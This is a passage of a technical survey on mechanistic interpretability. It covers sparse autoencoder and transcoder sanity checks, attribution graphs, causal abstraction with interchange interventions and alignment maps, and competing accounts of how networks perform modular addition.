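Researchers often judge a feature by asking a language model to describe the text that activates it, then testing whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights, and in many cases the scores were similar to those for the trained models. As with the random copies of BERT, the activations still carried information about the words in the input.

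Features in later layers of the trained models were less tied to single tokens, while those in random models stayed simple. Repeating the SAE training also helps distinguish trained models from random ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of stable features collapsed when GPT-2 had random weights, although the descriptions of its features could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made part of the SAE random, for example by fixing the feature directions at random values or letting them move only slightly during training. The best of these restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary SAEs, both for interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and for making targeted changes to the model's answers (0.73 compared with 0.72). So a successful edit doesn't establish that the SAE has found the model's own features.

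### A transcoder that computes something else

Transcoders raise a further problem, because they can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different computation from the layer's own. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows this with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

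When the training inputs were random numbers between −1 and 1, mixed with zeros, the transcoder learned almost exactly the layer's own units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature with the strength

ReLU(s(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b),

where s and b are constants. This feature activates on p and writes p to the output. The layer has no such unit and treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not.

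We can build a simplified version by hand with three non-negative inputs. Its memorising feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1). Three other features each write to one output. The first has strength ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the other two follow the same pattern.

| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Active units in the layer | Active features in the transcoder |
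| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |

If the training data contain only (1, 1, 1) and inputs with at most one non-zero number, this transcoder makes no errors. It also uses fewer features than an exact copy of the layer, so it scores better on the training objective. Olah found that memorising features appeared in the full model when the data repeated a point often enough and the pressure to use few features was strong enough.

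The last row of the table suggests a remedy. Lowering x₁ slightly from (1, 1, 1) changes one of the layer's outputs but all three of the transcoder's. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians,

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²,

which training can estimate cheaply by comparing the effects of small changes in random directions. This removed the memorising feature, though some of the other features were still slightly wrong. A transcoder may be able to cheat by adding features that are barely active but change steeply. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition probably adds irrelevant detail to the Jacobian.

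### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to draw the steps behind a model's answer to one prompt. Their cross-layer transcoder has features in every layer, and each feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If aᵏ lists the feature strengths in layer k, the predicted MLP output in layer ℓ is

ŷˡ = W^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) aˡ,

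where W^(k→ℓ) holds the directions that layer k's features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

A replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP. The best replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

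To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. They also add an error term to the transcoder's prediction of each MLP output, equal to the original output minus the prediction. All the outputs then match the original model's exactly. This match is not evidence for the features, because the error terms would produce it even if the transcoder always predicted zero.

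The attribution graph connects the words in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The connection from feature s to feature t has value a_s w_{s→t}, where a_s is the strength of s and w_{s→t} is the effect of one unit of s on t's input. With attention fixed, the values of all the connections into t add up to its total input. The full graph is too large to read, so an algorithm keeps the most influential parts, and researchers group similar features by hand.

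For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG". The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested these paths by changing features in the original model:

| Claim | Test in the original model | Result |
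| --- | --- | --- |
| One group of features promotes another | reverse the first group's strengths | usually the predicted direction of change |
| The graph ranks the influence of one feature on another correctly | remove a feature and measure the effect on later ones | rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Both models respond to changes in the same way | make matching changes in both | cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer, with errors growing over later layers |

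The tests support claims about which groups of features affect each other on a particular prompt, and in which direction. They give much weaker evidence about the size of an effect, or about effects many layers later. The researchers usually changed whole groups at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a path. They also held attention fixed during the changes, so the tests can't detect effects that work by redirecting attention.

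A graph of learned features can leave out a key step when attention performs it. When asked to choose the year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces "B" to a feature on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Error terms can also hide the explanation, because the graph doesn't show what produces them. In the graph for one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

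The graph also depends on the type of transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model's Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, it omits that process.

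### Decomposing the weights

Another approach is to explain the model's own weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that the weights are difficult to read directly because each neuron contributes to several features, which vary with the context. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) split a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original, with each input needing only a few of them. In toy models whose mechanisms were known, their method identified them better than an earlier method of the same kind.

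A decomposition into the network's own weights can't add a unit that the network lacks, such as the memorising feature in Olah's example, but there are many ways to split the same weights. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, (x₁, x₂), to its output. We can split it into one piece that copies x₁ and another that copies x₂, or into one piece that outputs their average in both places and another that outputs half their difference, with opposite signs. Both pairs add up to the same layer. The first split needs fewer pieces per input if usually only one number is non-zero, and the second needs fewer if the two numbers are usually equal. If neither pattern is common, there may be no reason to prefer either split.

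*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers this problem for a later method that decomposes language models. It suggests that, even with several constraints on the decomposition, there may be a whole space of equally good ones, all faithful to the network.

Researchers can also train a model with most of its weights fixed at zero, which Barez and colleagues list among the ways to make models interpretable by design. If each neuron has only five incoming connections, tracing an output back through three layers reaches at most 125 neurons in the third layer back. This makes circuits smaller, but they belong to the new model, not an existing one. Sparsity alone also doesn't determine which algorithm the model learns. The sum and difference networks for XOR each have six connections, so training could produce either.

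### More repeatable features

Some types of SAE are more repeatable than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. A feature counts as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
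| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most repeatable but reconstruct the activations less well. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, match the reconstruction of the larger TopK version with fewer unstable features, though they use more features at a time. Longer training helps only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable.

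Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to improve repeatability with little loss of reconstruction quality. They combined features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, stable features dominated the new dictionary, and its explained variance was close to normal. The method requires several training runs instead of one, and the further training made some features less repeatable.

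More repeatable features aren't necessarily closer to the true ones. In GPT-2, JumpReLU SAEs learned more repeatable features than TopK SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues tested both, along with two other types of SAE, on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types reached an explained variance of about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU and the other two recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

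## Matching a network to an algorithm by causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind the what-then-where strategy, in which researchers propose an algorithm and then look for the activations that hold its variables. Researchers using sparse autoencoders work in the opposite order, learning features first and interpreting them afterwards.

The standard example is (a = b) = (c = d), a task psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. Given two pairs of objects, the answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 if only one matches. The natural method, which we can call the two-relation algorithm, computes two intermediate variables, L, which is 1 if a = b, and R, which is 1 if c = d. It outputs 1 if L = R.

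### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a small network by hand for this task. A simplified version for bits has two hidden layers:

- First layer: h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c).
- Second layer: u₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), u₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂).
- Output: 1 − u₁ − u₂.

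The units h₁ and h₂ are both zero exactly when a = b, so we can propose that together they hold L, and likewise that h₃ and h₄ hold R. To test the claim about L, we use an interchange intervention, in which we run the network on one input (the base) but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with their values on another input (the source).

| Run | a, b, c, d | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | L | R | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
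| base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts the last output correctly. It takes L = 0 from the source and R = 0 from the base, and since these are equal, it outputs 1. Neither the source nor the base input gives 1 on its own, so the swap can't have just carried over the source's answer.

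Written as a formula, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (1/n²) Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

where the sum covers every pair of base and source among n inputs, and the bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Here there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and all of them match. If we wrongly claim that h₁ alone holds L, only 160 match exactly, an IIA of 62.5%.

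The formal definition covers more than the output. Let τ be the alignment map, which translates a complete state of the network into values for all the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

for every intervention i in a stated set. If each variable has its own group of neurons, with no overlap, researchers call the abstraction constructive. The definition requires L and R to have the right values after every intervention, whereas IIA checks only the final output. An IIA of 100% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

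### Variables that share neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in separate neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes x₁ AND x₂:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the output is true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose we claim that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. We take (0, 1) as the base and copy h₁ from (1, 1). Both variables should now be 1, so the algorithm predicts true. But h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small.

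The claim fails because the layer rotates the inputs by 20°. If we rotate the activations back, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. We can then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, which gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the output is true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. DAS rotates the base and source activations with a matrix R, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent then adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions.

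Geiger, Wu and their co-authors trained a network with 16 units per layer on the equality task, using lists of random numbers as the objects. When they matched variables to groups of neurons, the IIA for the two-relation algorithm was at most 73%. With DAS, the IIA for that algorithm was 100% in the first layer, 57% in the second and 50% in the third. For a rival algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in one step, the IIA stayed below 56% in every layer. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

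They also checked whether the variable they had found was a relation. They used a second rotation to look for the identity of the first object inside the directions that held L, and did not find it, with an IIA of about 50%. The same check gave a different result for BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 100%. But its directions split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT was storing the two words at that point rather than the relation between them, which was the researchers' description.

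DAS assumes that each variable occupies its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the layer's activation space. This is plausible because the next layer starts by multiplying the activations by weights, which makes linear information easy to use. But Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues in 2024, that store a symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. In these networks, no rotation puts each position's symbol in its own subspace.

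### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can recode each layer with any invertible function. Their Theorem 1 takes any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
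2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem states that some alignment map then makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network for all interventions that copy values from other runs, including runs already changed by such interventions.

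The equality task shows how the proof works. For simplicity, we match only L, in a layer with two neurons. We read each input as a binary number n from 0 to 15, and the map translates that input's activations into the new coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate stands for L, and we can look up L from it because n determines the whole input. The second coordinate is spare.

We now repeat the earlier swap. The base 1101 is number 13 and the source 1000 is number 8, so copying the first coordinate gives (8, 13). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. Input 8 has L = 0, and c and d differ in input 13, so the algorithm's answer is 1. We choose any unused activations that make the network output 1. After we do the same for all 240 mixed pairs, every swap matches.

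Assumption 2 lets us give different inputs different coordinates. Assumption 3 and the network's continuity give infinitely many activations for each answer, too many for a numbered list of inputs to use up. Assumption 5 covers runs without a swap, where translating the activations and then reversing the translation changes nothing. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer. The comparison of L with R is built into the map, so the network's later layers only need to be able to produce both answers.

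The hand-built network for the equality task breaks assumption 2, because its first layer is the same for a = b = 0 and a = b = 1. When a network discards information like this, no map can match it to an algorithm that needs the information later. One such algorithm stores a and later compares it with b. In that algorithm, copying a from 0000 or from 1100 should have different effects on a base with b = 0. But the two sources have identical activations in every hidden layer, so the network must respond the same way to both.

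Real networks may discard very little in this sense. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy assumption 2 with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also tested 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network, in ten repetitions, and found no two with the same activations.

### Maps that work on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They compared identity maps, which leave the neurons unchanged, with rotations and with non-linear maps made from small invertible networks. On the equality task, rotations reproduced the earlier DAS pattern, with IIA falling sharply in the third layer. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA for the two-relation algorithm in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map.

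With the most complex maps, IIA exceeded 80% even on a network that still had its random starting weights and so had learned nothing about equality.

Non-linear maps didn't succeed with every algorithm. IIA stayed around 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object. The map seems to have been too small, because the same kind of map exceeded 99% on its training data with 1,000 examples but reached no more than 55% with 1.28 million.

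The most informative experiment used networks with a known algorithm. The task was (P AND Q) OR (Q AND S), where P, Q and S each test whether two lists of numbers are equal. The and-or-and algorithm computes (P AND Q) and (Q AND S), then joins them with OR. The and-or algorithm computes Q and (P OR S), then joins them with AND. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the and-or-and algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the and-or algorithm's variables there. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

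| Algorithm built into the network | Kind of map | IIA for and-or-and | IIA for and-or |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| and-or-and | rotation | 100% | 75% |
| and-or | rotation | 65% | 100% |
| either | non-linear | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps removed almost all of the difference between the two algorithms' scores. The algorithms compute the same function, so a researcher using non-linear maps could have reported either one with an almost perfect score.

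The result was even more extreme in language models. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear maps, untrained Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, had an IIA of 100%. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, also matched the algorithm, though less well than before training.

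Theorem 1 doesn't cover these models, because they break assumption 5. They can still have a perfect IIA, because the test counts only runs with a swap. A non-linear map can turn a swap into whatever activations produce the right answer. If the base and source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. The algorithm is therefore not a causal abstraction of such a model, even at 100% IIA. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA exposes this failure.

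### Rocks, walls and networks

Philosophers have had a similar argument about physical objects. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object implements any finite automaton. Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B, A. A rock is in a different physical state at each moment, say r₁, r₂ and r₃. If A stands for "r₁ or r₃" and B stands for r₂, the rock also passes through A, B, A. John Searle made a related claim in 1992, that the molecules in a wall implement a word processor.

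David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these mappings require too little of the object because they cover only the sequence of states that actually occurred. A computer must also be disposed to behave correctly in states and on inputs that didn't occur. Chalmers also required the object to have a separate part for each component of the computation's state, with matching causal relations among the parts. A single list of states for the whole rock doesn't meet these conditions.

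Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Theorem 1 is a stronger triviality argument because it holds even under conditions much like Chalmers's. The match holds for swaps that never happen in ordinary runs, and each variable has its own coordinate. But a coordinate may depend on every neuron in a layer, so it is a separate part only after the map has recoded the layer. The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's claim, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

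They are inclined to accept the result. In their view, a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, because we can use the map to work out how to change the network to get each effect the algorithm predicts. They deny that every such algorithm explains the network well, and they want limits on the maps only when the goal is explanation.

### Restricting the maps

One of their examples shows what a limit has to exclude. In this "shortcut circuit" for the equality task, D₁ computes whether a = b, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. D₁ isn't connected to the output, so the circuit never combines two relations. But we can define

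L = D₁, R = (D₁ = D₂).

D₂ equals D₁ exactly when c = d, so R has the right value. In the earlier swap, the base 1101 has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so R = 0. To set L to 0 and keep R at 0, the map changes D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1. The output becomes 1, as the two-relation algorithm predicts, and every other swap also matches the algorithm's prediction.

Changing D₁ alone does not change the answer, though an engineer who read this as "D₁ holds L and the output depends on L" would expect it to. Intervening on L in this circuit means changing D₁ and D₂ together.

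Allowing only linear maps rules out the match. After a linear swap, D₂ would be the sum of one number from the source and one from the base. No threshold on such a sum can test whether two bits are equal, for the same reason that no threshold rule computes XOR. In the experiment with known algorithms, allowing only linear maps also selected the right algorithm.

Still, linearity is an assumption about how the network stores information. It excludes the recurrent networks that use magnitude to store position, and it also allows some false matches. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise IIA on small untrained networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. On the names task, Sutter and colleagues found cases in which a linear map's IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not specify a class of maps,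 and expect the right class to vary with the system and the task.

### The dispute over subspaces

Researchers also disagree about whether linear swaps reveal the mechanism that a network normally uses. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1, and a layer computes

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

with output 2h₂ + h₃. The network passes x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ never changes.

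Suppose we claim that x is stored along the diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂. When x = −1, the layer is (−1, 0, −1). Copying the value along the diagonal from a run with x = 1 adds (1, 1, 0), so the layer becomes (0, 1, −1) and the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for x = 1. The opposite swap also works, so IIA is 100%, even though h₃ still holds the old value. The difference between the two runs along the diagonal comes from h₁, but it reaches the output through h₂, along a pathway that is normally dormant.

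In a 2024 paper, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and colleagues called such cases "interpretability illusions" and argued that methods like DAS can produce them in language models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may be artefacts of how Makelov's team evaluated the method. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's team also argued that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the reply.

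The two sides disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Makelov's team don't reject all subspace interventions. They present a successful one from the indirect-object task, for which earlier circuit analysis had shown where to look. Wu's team dispute the diagnosis but acknowledge that the examples have helped the field.

In the example above, the diagonal direction is a cause of the output if a cause is anything whose change would change the output, but only h₃ qualifies if a cause has to carry the effect in ordinary runs. The first definition may be enough for someone who wants to steer the network, but a claim about the algorithm the network runs needs the second. We can test whether a direction meets the second definition by holding h₂ at its usual value of 0 during the swap. Swapping the diagonal direction then no longer changes the output, while swapping h₃ still does.

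The proof of Theorem 1 also maps swapped values to activations that no ordinary input produces. Researchers could reject any swap that produces such activations, but this wouldn't exclude the shortcut circuit, where ordinary inputs produce all four combinations of D₁ and D₂. It could also exclude correct descriptions. In the sum network for XOR, the intervention that showed how the output unit works set h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1, a combination that no pair of input bits produces.

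### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs a separate entry for every combination of inputs. One response is to require a map to work on inputs that weren't used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard favour this approach because people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

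How much this test rules out depends on how far the test inputs differ from the data used to train the map. The untrained Pythia models had a perfect IIA on new sentences with familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still had a perfect IIA with a non-linear map and a fairly high one with a linear map.

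This is good evidence that training had created something the map could use, but it doesn't establish that the algorithm is the right one. In the and-or experiments, the maps for both algorithms passed on new random inputs, and the match with the shortcut circuit holds for every possible input. There is also no obvious point at which inputs are new enough. A map that works for new names might fail on new sentence structures or in another language. The most defensible choice is to test the range of inputs the claim is meant to cover, but that range depends on the researcher's purpose rather than on the network.

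### Charging for complexity

Another approach is to prefer simple maps. Researchers also debated how complex probes should be, because a complex enough probe can learn the property it is meant to detect. They proposed several remedies, including plotting accuracy against complexity, but never agreed on a limit.

This kind of plot is also informative for alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA at several stages of training for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which starts to learn the names task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer maps reached 100% only later, and the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. A simpler map is therefore enough as the model learns more. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't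 formalize the intuition.

To choose one map from such a plot, we need to decide how much extra complexity a reduction in errors justifies. One way to do this is the principle of minimum description length, which adds the number of bits needed to describe the map to the number needed to record its errors. But the choice then depends on how much data the researcher collected and on the language used to describe maps. Suppose a simple map takes 1,000 bits and fails on 2% of swaps, while a complex one takes 100,000 bits and never fails. Recording which swaps fail takes about 0.14 bits per swap, so the complex map has the shorter total description once there are more than about 700,000 swaps. A complexity penalty also wouldn't exclude the shortcut circuit, because its map needs only one extra logic gate.

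### Stricter tests of a given map

Part of the problem is that IIA is a lenient score. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 scores on systems with agreed explanations, including a gas, a predator–prey model and a simulated 1970s processor. They also built six pairs of explanations, each with one valid and one invalid, in which the invalid explanation's fault was hard to see from ordinary behaviour. IIA detected two of the six faults.

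Their own score, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six faults. It samples interventions on several variables at once and measures how far the system's response is from the algorithm's prediction. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should have no effect if they are irrelevant. Versions without this step missed two faults. About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations, but rare errors take more. If an explanation fails on 1% of interventions, about 300 random ones are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

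CAE can reject a wrong explanation for a given map, but it doesn't determine which maps to allow. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still make a map complicated enough to pass.

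## Rival accounts of how networks do arithmetic

Several teams have explained how networks do arithmetic. Some worked from the same trained weights, so we can compare their explanations directly. Much of this work uses modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number n. On a clock, n is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They concluded that it places numbers on circles and adds their angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/n. The network turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them:

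cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c the logit

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which is largest when c is the right answer.

For example, take n = 6 and k = 1, so that each number is 60° further round the circle than the last. To add 2 and 5, we combine the angles 120° and 300°. Their cosines are −0.5 and 0.5, and their sines are 0.87 and −0.87, so the formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87. The point with these values is at 60° and stands for 1, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 6. The logits for the answers 0 to 5 are 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −0.5.

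With n = 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network avoids this by adding up the logits for five frequencies, which peak together only at the right answer. A formula using only these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing them reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

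### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza, in networks trained to add modulo 59. The Clock has to multiply values from a by values from b, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant in one network, so that it could only add the two embeddings before its MLP. The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

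midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies at half the total angle or directly opposite, depending on the sign of the first factor. Doubling its angle gives the right total in both cases. An MLP can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

With n = 6, the sums 0 + 1 and 3 + 4 both leave remainder 1. Their midpoints lie at 30° and 210°, and doubling either angle gives 60°. But 2 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The Pizza's logits are the Clock's multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which gives the right answer these logits:

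| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 5 | 1 | 0 |

When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. In the constant-attention network, one circle alone gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%. The full constant-attention network and the network with ordinary attention were both always right, so they compute the same function.

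Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect, while in the Clock the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It should be near zero for the Pizza because that logit depends on the difference.

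| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention, the measurements shifted sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. But only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so neither algorithm describes the rest.

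### One algorithm or two?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. The researchers took the two networks published by Zhong's team and examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In the Clock, these inputs should lie on the edge of a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally.

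They also explain why the earlier measurements could mislead. The input to a typical neuron is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the network uses only the midpoint. If they differ, its gradients become less symmetric even though it still only adds the two embeddings before the MLP. Low gradient symmetricity therefore rules out a pure Pizza but is weak evidence for the Clock.

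Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that both types of network use a single algorithm. The two types still differed significantly on both of Zhong's measurements, although their ranges overlapped. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also received a term that depends directly on a + b, so attention was doing a little multiplication. At most, we can conclude that the ordinary-attention networks are much closer to the Pizza algorithm than Zhong and colleagues thought.

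The earlier *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treated both algorithms as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each neuron narrows the answer to a group of numbers near one another on its circle, and combining enough groups leaves only one number. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer networks, in which neurons with varied frequencies and phases cancel each other's errors, as in a majority vote.

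The Clock and the Pizza combine a and b differently, but at this level of detail they are the same algorithm, much as a graph search is the same whether a programmer stores the nodes still to be visited in a list or a queue.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects, and doing two in a row gives another permutation. There are 120 permutations of five objects. Several teams trained one-hidden-layer networks to take two permutations, x and y, and output the result of doing y and then x.

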